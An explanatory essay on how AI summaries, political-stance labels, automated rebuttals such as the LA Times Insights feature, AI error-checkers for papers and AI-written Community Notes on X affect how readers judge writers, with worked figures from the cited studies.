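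Google maintains that Overviews help websites. In Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary of its case, Overviews make searching easier and more satisfying and link people to useful pages, which could increase both searches and traffic. Google has also claimed that visits from results pages with Overviews are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no support for these claims. People with Overviews didn't search more often, stay longer on the sites they visited, or rate their searches as better. The study's two weeks may be too short for new habits to form, and some sites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Overviews increased commenting on Reddit, one of the sites that Overviews cite most.

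When a reader doesn't click through, a newspaper loses advertising revenue, and Keane's reader doesn't find out about the buses. Neither study tested what people believed after they stopped at the summary, so the link between fewer clicks and a damaged reputation remains a plausible inference.

### From news brands to individual writers

The surveys asked about news sources, so their results may not apply to individual writers. There is little evidence on what readers think of the person in the byline. A BBC reader has seen hundreds of BBC stories and can weigh one bad summary against them, but someone who first sees Keane's name in an AI Overview has no other work of hers to judge by. However, that reader may soon forget her name, while a news outlet's logo is easier to remember.

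A columnist also has more to lose from changes that wouldn't count as errors. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of American news articles from the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. The summaries rarely contradicted the articles, but they changed the tone. When an article expressed anger, 56% of the summaries toned it down, and when it had a political slant, 31% were more neutral. Summaries also made the writing less personal.

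The tools softened 41% of articles favorable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. The researchers think the difference may reflect how writers express praise and hostility, rather than bias in the software. They used a language model to judge tone, so the percentages may not be exact.

Many readers will welcome a calmer version of the news, and calming a straight report may do the reporter no harm. But if Keane wrote an angry column because she thought the council had behaved disgracefully, a mild summary makes her seem to have no strong feelings about it. Readers won't see a mistake to blame her for, but they may find her dull or wonder why she bothered to write the column.

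Specialists' judgment probably matters most to an individual writer, and specialists are also best placed to spot a mistake. But their spotting it doesn't always help the author. A colleague who noticed the flaw in Elsevier's Q&A about Williams-Hoffman's paper would have had to read the paper to learn that Elsevier, not Williams-Hoffman, had been careless.

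## What happens when an AI labels or rebuts an author's argument?

A stance label or an AI rebuttal can change how readers see an author without misquoting her, because it adds a judgment on her argument. The best-known case began on March 3, 2025, when the Los Angeles Times added a feature called Insights to its opinion pieces. By the next day, the paper had removed the feature from a column about the Ku Klux Klan.

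### Insights and the Klan column

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the medical entrepreneur who has owned the Times since 2018, announced the feature in *A letter to readers* (2025). He wrote that the paper would label writing with a point of view, including reviews and news commentary, as "Voices", and that Insights would appear on some of it. A reader who presses the Insights button gets a political label, an annotated summary of the piece and a list of differing views from other sources. According to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day*, the label is one of five, from "left" through "center" to "right", and comes from a partnership with the news startup Particle. Futurism reported that Perplexity's technology helped generate the text.

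No editor reviews any of this before readers see it. Soon-Shiong's letter called AI "experimental" and asked readers to report mistakes.

He said he wanted to widen the range of opinion in a famously liberal section. The Associated Press article *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* quotes him telling Fox News that with only one side, "it's just going to be an echo chamber". He had already blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris and said he wanted more conservative or moderate columnists. Critics accused him of courting Donald Trump, which he denied.

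The Los Angeles Times columnist Gustavo Arellano had written in February about the hundredth anniversary of Anaheim throwing out four city council members tied to the Klan. The current council had let the anniversary pass without comment. Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on Anaheim's history. Under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", Insights added that some local histories portray the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter, posted screenshots and wrote that the AI had "well, actually"-ed the KKK. A few hours later, the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from the column but kept it on other pieces.

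In many news reports, human journalists left out the sentence's last four words, dropping a qualifier just as AI summaries do. Without those words, the sentence seems to excuse the Klan rather than criticize the people who do. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* recounts that Arellano made this point himself in a follow-up on March 7. The managing editor, Hector Becerra, agreed that the sentence "did not defend the KKK", but thought its backward phrasing had led people to misread it. A month after the affair, the Associated Press was still ending the quotation before those four words.

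Arellano told readers that the tool had correctly described local accounts as playing down the Klan, and that this was the point of his column. If he was right, the worst mistake was the heading, which presented a sentence that agreed with him as a different view. A fact-checker comparing the sentence with Anaheim's local histories would have found no error in it. But someone who knew the column only through Insights could conclude that he had overlooked the very point he was making.

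He was harsher about the tool's other two notes on the column, calling them "wildly out of context". According to one of them, critics thought attention to the Klan's past distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city.

When CNN interviewed Soon-Shiong, hours after the AI's additions were removed, he had seen neither them nor the column. In the version of CNN's story reposted as WebJosh's *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*, he took the removal as evidence that the newspaper had working checks. But a reporter with a large following at a rival newspaper had caught the problem. Williams-Hoffman, whose research paper Elsevier's software misdescribed, had no such help and waited weeks.

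The journalists' union had objected before any of this happened. Its vice-chair, Matt Hamilton, said the union supported separating news from opinion more clearly, but that analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" risked damaging confidence in the news. The union also thought the money would have been better spent on reporters. Mariel Garza, a former editorials editor who had resigned over the Harris decision, objected that writers might find it offensive to see their work sorted into simple categories.

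Matt Lewis, a conservative columnist new to the paper, mostly liked Insights. He had written that callousness was central to the second Trump administration, and the tool generated the counterargument that limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions protect American workers. Lewis found its counterpoints "very fair". He is a self-described Reagan Republican who once worked for Tucker Carlson's Daily Caller, and he was amused that the tool had rated his column "center-left".

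The Los Angeles Times kept Insights after the Klan episode and was still running it on opinion pieces in April 2025, when Becerra told staff that the paper had "moved on" from a separate idea of Soon-Shiong's, a graphic "bias meter" that never launched. The paper still has a page that describes Insights in the present tense and invites feedback, but it is unclear from that page whether the tool still runs on new columns.

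### Center of what?

Lewis had no way to disprove the label "center-left". The Times refers to "the political spectrum" without defining it, and researchers who have tried to define it for a language model have written very different instructions.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tried several prompts for sorting news into left, center and right. In one, "center" meant either little political bias or a balance of left and right views. In another, they added support for balanced budgets as a sign of the center, so an article that argued passionately for a balanced budget might be labeled center. They also told the model in that prompt to consider the news organization, if the article mentioned it, and gave BBC News as an example of a centrist one, so an author's label could depend partly on her employer.

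Another prompt from the same study defined bias as a feature of the writing, not of the choice of events to cover. The prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) instead counted "issue coverage" as evidence of slant. It also listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although that is the tax's ordinary legal name in the United States. A columnist who argued for abolishing the "estate tax" would have given the model a reason to classify her as left-leaning.

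Even a well-defined scale has to fit many positions onto one line. Suppose Ruth Keane's column gets the label "Center Left" because she wants fewer cars and more buses, and a rival columnist opposes the closure on behalf of cleaners who drive to work before the buses start. The rival might get the same label for standing up for low-paid workers, even though the two columnists disagree about the only question either of them wrote about.

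The line also depends on the country. The datasets in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) are American, so "left" mostly means liberal and Democratic, and "right" conservative and Republican. Where a dataset separated moderates from extremists, the researchers merged them to get three classes. Lewis thought his label came from his criticism of Trump, which seems likely. His case shows how, on a scale built around two parties, criticism from within one party can be mislabeled as support for the other.

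Models can also confuse a topic with a position on it. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) had three models, BERT, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, label Guardian articles connected with the war in Ukraine. Two of them put a feature headlined "A Russian Sami smokes some fish" on the left, and the third put it in the center. Smoking fish has no obvious political slant, so perhaps the two models associated the Sami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, with the left. One model placed a photo journey along the Finnish-Russian border on the right, while the others called it centrist.

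Labels become easier to check when they name what the author is for or against. Computer scientists use the term "stance detection" for deciding whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral toward a stated target. Stance is different from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. An author's stance can also change with the target. Keane supports closing Market Street after the city adds buses but opposes closing it before then. The label "supports a weekend closure, with more buses first" would give readers more information than "Center Left", and she could correct it by quoting a sentence.

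### How well models guess the label

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' labels for 12,000 American political news articles with labels from AllSides, a company that rates media bias. The sample had equal numbers of left, center and right articles. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48.0% of the AllSides labels, GPT-5 matched 47.5%, and the weakest, Ministral 3 14B, matched 33.5%.

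Guessing would give about 33%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance a model did, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For the best model it comes to

(0.480 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.22.

Most of the models labeled too many articles centrist, which the researchers call "center-collapse". They suspect that safety training makes models use more cautious language, but they did not test this. An operator using such a model would tend to tell readers that a partisan columnist is a moderate. Combined with the AI browsers that tone down angry articles, this could hide a writer's strong views from readers.

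An older test suggests that the intermediate labels are especially unreliable. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) had models rate news outlets, given only their names, on a five-step scale like the one Insights uses. GPT-3.5 matched 50% of the reference ratings, compared with 26% for always answering "center". It correctly identified 71% of left outlets and 82% of right ones, but only 32% of center-left and 33% of center-right ones. LLaMA 3 70B correctly identified just 5% of center-right outlets. Rating a famous outlet by name differs from reading a column, and these models are long out of date. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model can mistake "center-left" for the label on either side of it.

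Newer systems may well score higher than any of these, but the scores measure agreement with a person's rating, and people disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues cite research in which readers differed over whether an article was biased, in which direction and how strongly, partly because of their own politics. Kennedy and colleagues therefore treat the AllSides labels as a practical reference rather than the truth. When a model's label for Keane's column differs from a rater's, either label may be wrong, or both may be defensible.

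Models do better when they have a specific claim to judge a text against. In *Finding Common Ground* (2025), the top three of six language models outperformed earlier systems at judging short texts against a stated claim. In one common method, the software takes Keane's column as a premise and "Keane supports closing Market Street" as a hypothesis, then determines whether the column implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), which uses a version of this method, warns that stance and implication aren't quite the same. It also warns that topics missing from a model's training data remain difficult, and local newspaper columns are full of such topics.

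### What readers do with a label

People become more confident in their opinion of an article after seeing an AI's opinion, whether or not the AI is reliable. Wang and colleagues asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, center or right and rate their confidence, then showed them GPT-4's label with an explanation and let them answer again. Confidence rose even when GPT-4's label disagreed with the publisher's rating. The odds that someone changed their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. If brief explanations changed 10% of answers, for example, detailed ones would change about 25%. Adding an explanation to clarify a vague label may therefore also make a wrong label more convincing.

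The participants were doing a labeling task, while someone reading a newspaper may not care where a column falls on a scale. Readers of the Times also have to press a button to see the label. But those who press it are presumably curious, and language models are best at producing long, reasonable-sounding explanations.

Accuracy labels can have a very large effect. For *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people rated headlines that carried a ChatGPT-generated verdict, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". The study's test statistic, F(3, 5062) = 831.62, allows a rough estimate of how much of the variation in perceived accuracy the verdict explained, leaving aside what other factors explained:

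(3 × 831.62) / (3 × 831.62 + 5,062) ≈ 0.33.

The same calculation for participants' political leaning gives about 0.005. Politics still affected how people used the verdict, since they rated headlines favorable to their own side higher when ChatGPT approved of them and sharply lower when it didn't. A headline gives a reader little other information, so a verdict probably has less effect on someone who has read a whole column.

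A political label might work differently, by showing readers whose side they would be joining. In *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, Benton (2025) argued that such ratings make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative shopkeeper who finds Keane's bus plan sensible would have to accept that he now agrees with the center left. Michael Davis, a media researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), similarly thought a "Center Left" label would be more likely to drive other readers away than to give them useful information. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments above measured how people classified articles or rated headlines, not whether a political label stops an argument from persuading readers.

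Telling readers that a machine wrote a rebuttal may not weaken it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about public policies, some labeled as AI-written and some as human-written. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the study found no evidence that labels made the messages significantly less persuasive. Older participants responded somewhat less favorably to AI-labeled messages than to human-labeled ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of UK adults, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had little other effect. The two results are compatible, because a reader can doubt a text and still be persuaded by its argument.

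The Times's disclaimer that its journalists don't produce Insights therefore probably does little to help an author whose column gets a bad rebuttal. The effect on readers' opinion of the author is less certain, because a reader could be persuaded by Insights that Lewis was wrong about refugees and still think he wrote a good column.

### Error flags on research papers

Scientists now face software that looks for mistakes in their published work. A 2024 paper in the journal Chemosphere, which warned about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils, helped prompt its development. To find the daily limit for a 60-kilogram adult, the researchers multiplied 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000. Their exposure estimate of 34,700 nanograms a day therefore looked close to the limit when it was less than a tenth of it.

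People soon showed that a language model could find the error in seconds. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (Gibney, 2025) described two projects that followed. The Black Spatula Project, an open-source effort with hundreds of volunteer advisers, had analyzed about 500 papers. YesNoError, which paid for its work with its own cryptocurrency, had analyzed more than 37,000 in two months. Both extract a paper's text, tables and images, then prompt a reasoning model to look for errors in calculations, methods, facts and references, sometimes in several passes.

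The Black Spatula project contacted authors privately, while YesNoError posted flagged papers on its website, many before any human had verified the problem. Michèle Nuijten, who studies research methods at Tilburg University, warned that a mistaken accusation can still damage a reputation.

Black Spatula estimated that about 10% of its alleged errors were wrong. Nick Brown, a research-integrity specialist, checked 40 papers that YesNoError had flagged and found 14 false positives, or 35%. One kind of mistake was reporting that a figure was missing when it was there. YesNoError's founder, Matt Schlicht, reported a much better result for about 100 mathematical errors. He said 90% of the authors replied, and all but one of those who replied agreed with the software. Arithmetic is probably the easiest thing to get right, and much of what Brown checked concerned the writing.

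A later checker, built on GPT-5, also kept to objective mistakes such as faulty formulas and calculations. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran it on published AI research for *To Err Is Human*, and experts confirmed 263 of the 316 errors they reviewed, or 83.2%. Most were minor. That is a useful success rate for an author checking a draft, but less comforting for one whose paper is already on a public list. If a paper has five flags and each has the same independent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is

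1 − 0.832⁵ ≈ 0.60.

Error flags have a clear advantage over stance labels because the author and her critics can check the calculation themselves. When the software is right, readers badly need to know, even if the flag embarrasses the author. But waiting a few days for her reply before publishing the flag would do readers little harm, and she could quickly point out a mistake in it, such as a figure marked missing that is on page six.

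### False balance or a wider view?

Critics of Insights argue that automatic counterarguments create false balance by presenting a weak or discredited view as a serious alternative. Molloy, in *Spicy Autocomplete*, granted that the Klan sentence was "not technically wrong" but thought that the Klan, of all groups, did not need a devil's advocate. Futurism similarly complained that the notes repeated claims softening the Klan's image without answering them. The false-balance objection is stronger than the charge that the AI defended the Klan. A tool built to supply opposing views will look for some for any column, whereas an editor could decide that this one needed none.

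Soon-Shiong's case is stronger for ordinary political disputes. A reader of Lewis's column might not have known how supporters of the refugee restrictions justify them, and Lewis, who had the most reason to resent the AI's reply, thought it was fair. Many people would never look for a reply themselves. PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* urged readers to consult a range of sources rather than only a chatbot. That is good advice, but most people won't do that much after reading one column.

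Some of the rebuttals, however, hardly widen anyone's view. When David Helvarg wrote about possible cuts to the federal agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, the rebuttal from Insights was that Trump's supporters see them as part of a broader effort to shrink government. Readers presumably knew that, and it doesn't address what the agency does or what would happen without it. In another example, from Euronews, the tool's rebuttal was that conservative groups believe LGBTQ+ visibility policies promote "toxic normalization". Readers learn that some people object, and what phrase they use, but get no reason to agree. If a rebuttal instead reported that shops on a closed street in another city had lost customers, Keane could look up the street and reply that it had no buses.

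Automatic rebuttals can do either, and the operator can't tell which just by checking whether each sentence is true. Someone also has to judge whether the rebuttal answers the author's actual argument and whether the opposing case deserves the space. The Times had opinion staff who could have made those judgments but didn't involve them.

Arellano was relaxed about all this and compared Insights to the comments section, which readers "can engage with" or ignore. The comparison is fair in that readers choose whether to open Insights. But Insights carries the newspaper's name, unlike a reader's comment, and an author may reasonably mind more when her own paper publishes a reply to her that no one there has read.

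## What changes when AI writes community notes?

Community Notes are short corrections or additions that appear under other people's posts on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers wrote them all until September 2025, when X began letting automated accounts propose them too. Software now writes more than half of the notes the public sees. Volunteers still judge each AI-written note before it appears, whereas nobody at the Los Angeles Times read what Insights added to a column.

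### How a note gets onto a post

Suppose Ruth Keane posts on X that 9,000 cars a day use Market Street. A contributor, someone who has signed up for the program, proposes a note saying that the city counted 7,400 cars a day, not 9,000. At first only other contributors see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm turns their ratings into a status. If the status is "helpful", the note appears under Keane's post for everyone. Most notes stay at "needs more ratings".

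Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm while they were working at Twitter. (Birdwatch was the program's first name.) The algorithm doesn't simply count votes. It tries to predict each rating from who gave it and which note it was for:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating from user u for note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The term μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and iᵤ reflects how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. The software infers both viewpoints from past ratings, and in practice a rater's viewpoint lines up closely with left and right in politics. The predicted rating is higher when the rater and the note lean the same way and lower when they lean opposite ways.

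The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal after the model accounts for everyone's viewpoint and generosity. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if its iₙ was at least 0.40 and counted as unhelpful if its iₙ was −0.08 or lower.

To see how this works, let μ be 0.2, let all raters be equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and give right-leaning raters a viewpoint of 1 and left-leaning ones −1. If 80% of each group find the note about the traffic count helpful, the note has no leaning, so fₙ = 0 and

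0.8 = 0.2 + iₙ, which gives iₙ = 0.6.

The note appears. Now someone proposes a second note: "Keane wants to punish people who drive." It gets 90 ratings from the right, all helpful, and 10 from the left, all unhelpful. For the two groups,

1 = 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ

0 = 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ

Adding the equations gives 1 = 0.4 + 2iₙ, so iₙ = 0.3. The second note stays hidden even though 90% of its ratings were favorable, compared with 80% for the first. Twitter's earlier rule required 84% favorable ratings, so it would have published the attack on Keane and hidden the correction.

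The real calculation also penalizes large values, and the penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoints. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note needs support from raters with different viewpoints to score well. The penalty also makes it hard for a note with few ratings to score well. After a first run, the algorithm drops unreliable raters, such as those whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and runs again.

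### What an AI writer has to do

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI note writers fit into this process. Members of the public can build these writers, and X supplies them with posts in four feeds, sorted by how strongly users have signaled that a post may be misleading. In June 2026 the smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day, all of which had drawn several requests for a note. The largest averaged 24,389, and a post could enter it without any request if a user had replied with something like "@grok is this true?", a question to X's chatbot. One such reply may therefore be enough to send Keane's post to AI note writers.

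A new AI writer must pass three tests on its 50 latest notes before contributors see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have links that work. A classifier must rate at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. Another model, trained on past ratings, scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

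None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A false note could pass all three if it was polite, kept to the subject and linked to a page that loaded. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 had published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / all rated notes counted

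The count covers the last 14 days. It leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so a writer doesn't lose out because few people saw a post. Suppose a writer has 200 notes that count, of which raters found 36 helpful and 8 unhelpful, with the other 156 undecided. Its hit rate is

(36 − 8) / 200 = 14%.

A writer with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day. Each further percentage point adds 30, so a writer at 14% may submit 170. Above 15%, each point adds 60, until the limit reaches its maximum of 500 at 20%. A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes. X uses the hit rate over the last 100 notes instead if that is higher, and it also stops writers from increasing their output too suddenly. If raters reject at least three of a writer's last five decided notes, its limit drops to five a day or fewer.

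Human writers don't face this quota, and most would do badly under it. Raters find 10.4% of their notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4% when calculated in much the same way as for AI writers. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

The formula also affects which posts attract notes. An accurate note that divides raters usually stays undecided, which lowers the writer's hit rate. The builder of an AI writer therefore has a reason to avoid heated disputes and look for mistakes that almost everyone will recognize. Keane will probably get more AI notes about her traffic figures than about whether the closure would be fair to shopkeepers.

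### X's own writer

The largest AI note writer belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind X and its chatbot, Grok. This Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, one trained on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. It gets posts through the same feeds as outside writers and has the same quota.

The AI note writer discards most of the posts it receives. Over four weeks in June 2026, it received 682,889 posts through its largest feed. A model that predicts whether a post will end up with a helpful note kept 116,649 of them. Grok drafted notes for 76,787 posts, and automated filters let through notes on 8,981. Raters approved notes on 946 posts. Another model monitors incoming ratings and can withdraw a note after as few as three.

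Across all feeds, the Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed that month and 52% of those X showed to the public. It used only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues also report that the number of helpful notes per day rose 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

Six people who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI wrote the paper, so the operator is assessing its own product. Outsiders can check much of the counting because X publishes the notes and ratings, but the interpretation is more doubtful. The paper takes the 42% to mean that volunteers saw no need to propose an alternative, but some may not have seen the post, and others may have lost interest in writing notes now that software writes so many.

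The change was quick. In the fall of 2025, a Tow Center analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the period to March 2026, counted 27 enrolled AI accounts. By May, Alexios Mantzarlis was complaining in Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that people clearly value the AI notes.

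Mantzarlis's objection is stronger when applied to SpaceXAI. X tells users on its help page that the notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. That may be true of each note, and raters can reject any of them, but a company whose own software drafts half the published notes has considerable influence over which posts get corrected and how the corrections read.

Readers may not realize that an AI wrote the note under Keane's post. X marks AI notes in purple text on the rating form and on the note's details page, so someone who only glances at the note could easily miss the label.

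### A test from outside the company

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though both have also published with members of X's Community Notes team. Their system used Grok to research each post and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether the post needed a note and, if so, write it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts.

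On a scale from 0 for "not helpful" to 100 for "helpful", neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. This is a weakness because the system depends on agreement between the two sides. The difference was also modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post. The two notes got the same rating in 71% of those comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

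Yet X showed the public 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker blame much of this gap on timing. Their software could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the algorithm's penalty for having few ratings keeps their scores down. The median AI note had 22 ratings, and the median human note had 51.

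To make the comparison fairer, the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the scores. The AI notes scored higher, 0.21 against 0.18. Slightly more of them would have reached the public, 2.4% against 1.9%, but that difference could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that raters like AI notes at least as much as human ones, and weaker evidence that more AI notes would reach the public if both kinds arrived at the same time.

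AI-written notes may no longer arrive late. By June 2026, a tenth of the posts in the largest feed appeared there within nine minutes of publication. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

When raters gave a note less than full marks, they chose "note not needed" as a reason in 36.6% of ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. This often happened when the software had taken a joke, satire or a personal opinion as a factual claim. If Keane jokes that the council would pave the river to create more parking, an AI writer may point out that the council has no such plan. Raters are meant to keep that note from appearing, and they evidently notice the problem.

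### What a note does to the person who gets one

Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared on a post, and another in which notes raised by 103% the odds that an author would delete a misleading post. If 10% of authors would have deleted such a post anyway, about 18% would delete it with a note attached. Some of them presumably accept the correction, while others may just want the argument to stop.

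*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that a community note typically appears after roughly 80% of a post's engagement (likes, replies and reposts) has already happened. By then, most of the post's readers have usually seen it without the note. Faster AI notes should reach more of those readers. That helps the public when the note is right, but when it is wrong, the author has less time to be read without it.

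People whose posts get notes don't seem to lose followers. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) tracked follower counts around 3,516 posts from 2024, before AI note writers existed. It compared accounts whose posts had a visible note with accounts whose posts had none yet or never got one. The average effect on daily follower growth was 0.01 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Large accounts had small losses in only some versions of the analysis. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the program, cites a study in which people with smaller followings often gained followers after a note.

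Followers may be loyal for political or social reasons, and the notes may mostly affect people who don't already follow the author. The accounts with notes in Bobek and Pröllochs's study had about 800,000 followers on average, so the study is weak evidence about a local columnist. A follower count also doesn't measure what an editor or a colleague thinks of her.

Notes don't appear to make authors more careful either. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note, and compared them with accounts whose proposed notes had stayed hidden. After a first public note, authors posted about as much as before, with no detectable overall change in their number of misleading posts. But the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had been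 most misleading, as judged by a GPT model, posted 10.2% more. The increase in their misleading posts was less certain. Perhaps public correction made these authors defiant, though the study can't show their motives.

These results mostly concern people whose posts were misleading. Someone who posts an accurate figure and gets a wrong note could react quite differently, and so could her readers.

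An earlier note can also affect whether an author's next post is selected for annotation. The model that chooses posts for the Community Writer uses the number of notes the author has had, how many ratings they drew and how raters judged them, along with follower numbers, posting history and whether the account is a known parody. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found that human volunteers were also selective, favoring posts by authors with more exposure to misinformation and annotating Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'.

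Using an author's record to choose which posts to check makes sense if the aim is to find errors quickly, because a few accounts spread much of the misinformation online. But it also risks giving authors more notes because they have had notes before. If Keane and a rival columnist post the same wrong traffic figure, the software may pick hers because of her past notes, and the new note then becomes part of her record. Raters can still reject the note, but they have no say over which posts the software examines.

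### Appeals, and Meta's version

Short of suing, an author on X who disagrees that a note provides important context about their post can ask for another review, but no editor at X will rewrite the note.

Meta runs a similar program on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As of September 2026, Meta's *Community Notes* page describes people writing and rating the notes and mentions no AI writers. Software checks whether raters who usually disagree have agreed on a note. It also detects near-identical posts so that contributors can decide whether the note belongs on those too.

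Authors get a notification when a community note goes up. They can't remove it, but they can ask for a review, in which different contributors rate it. The note stays visible during the review. Its status can change for two weeks after publication and then locks, so authors have reason to object promptly.

Both appeals are mainly about whether a note is useful. Keane could show that the city had corrected its traffic count, but she would still need raters to care about the correction.

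### Why "helpful" doesn't mean accurate

The rating formula has no term for truth. If 80% of raters on the left and 80% on the right believe a false note about Market Street, its iₙ is 0.6, the same as for a true note with equal support. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that large groups might rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. Requiring agreement between opponents protects an author from the prejudices of one side but not from a mistake that both sides share. It may also give her little protection when the subject is obscure, since few raters will know how many cars use a street in her city.

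The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's experiment are consistent with this. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. But among ratings below full marks, they called AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%). Raters seem to have preferred the AI notes more for their sources and tone than for greater accuracy. Training a model on past ratings, as SpaceXAI has done, could make its notes more accurate, but it could also just make them more agreeable.

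A note's rating can change without any change in the facts. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a post's claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. The note reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The account behind the post, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note's status went back to "needs more ratings". The Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which that channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

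Still, many published notes are accurate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But volunteers wrote those notes before AI systems wrote any, and medicine has plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may not apply to an AI-written note about a local dispute.

An author also can't take comfort from the absence of a note. The same paper cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. Some of the hidden notes are wrong, but others are correct and stay hidden because raters disagreed about them or too few people rated them.

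### When Grok answers directly

A reader who doesn't want to wait for a note can reply to Keane's post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok. No contributor rates the answer before it appears, and people with opposing views don't have to agree on it. If Grok confuses her Market Street with one in another city, everyone reading the thread can see the wrong answer immediately.

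Grok can check facts well when it has the right material, as it did in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study of AI Overviews. In a public thread, it has to find the evidence itself and work out whether the author was joking, which is where Li and Bakker's writer often went wrong.

Grok drafted notes for posts in several feeds. In the largest, according to the Community Writer's own figures, only 1.2% of the posts with a draft ended up with a note that raters approved. Many of the discarded drafts may have been accurate, since the filters and raters mainly judge whether people will find a note helpful, so this figure isn't an error rate for Grok's public replies. But those replies reach readers without any of this screening.

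X launched Collaborative Notes in February 2026. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that Grok drafts a note on request and revises it as contributors send ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) places this between fully automated fact-checking and software that only summarizes what people have written. An author might reasonably prefer a collaborative note to an instant reply, although the note under her post can change after she has answered it.

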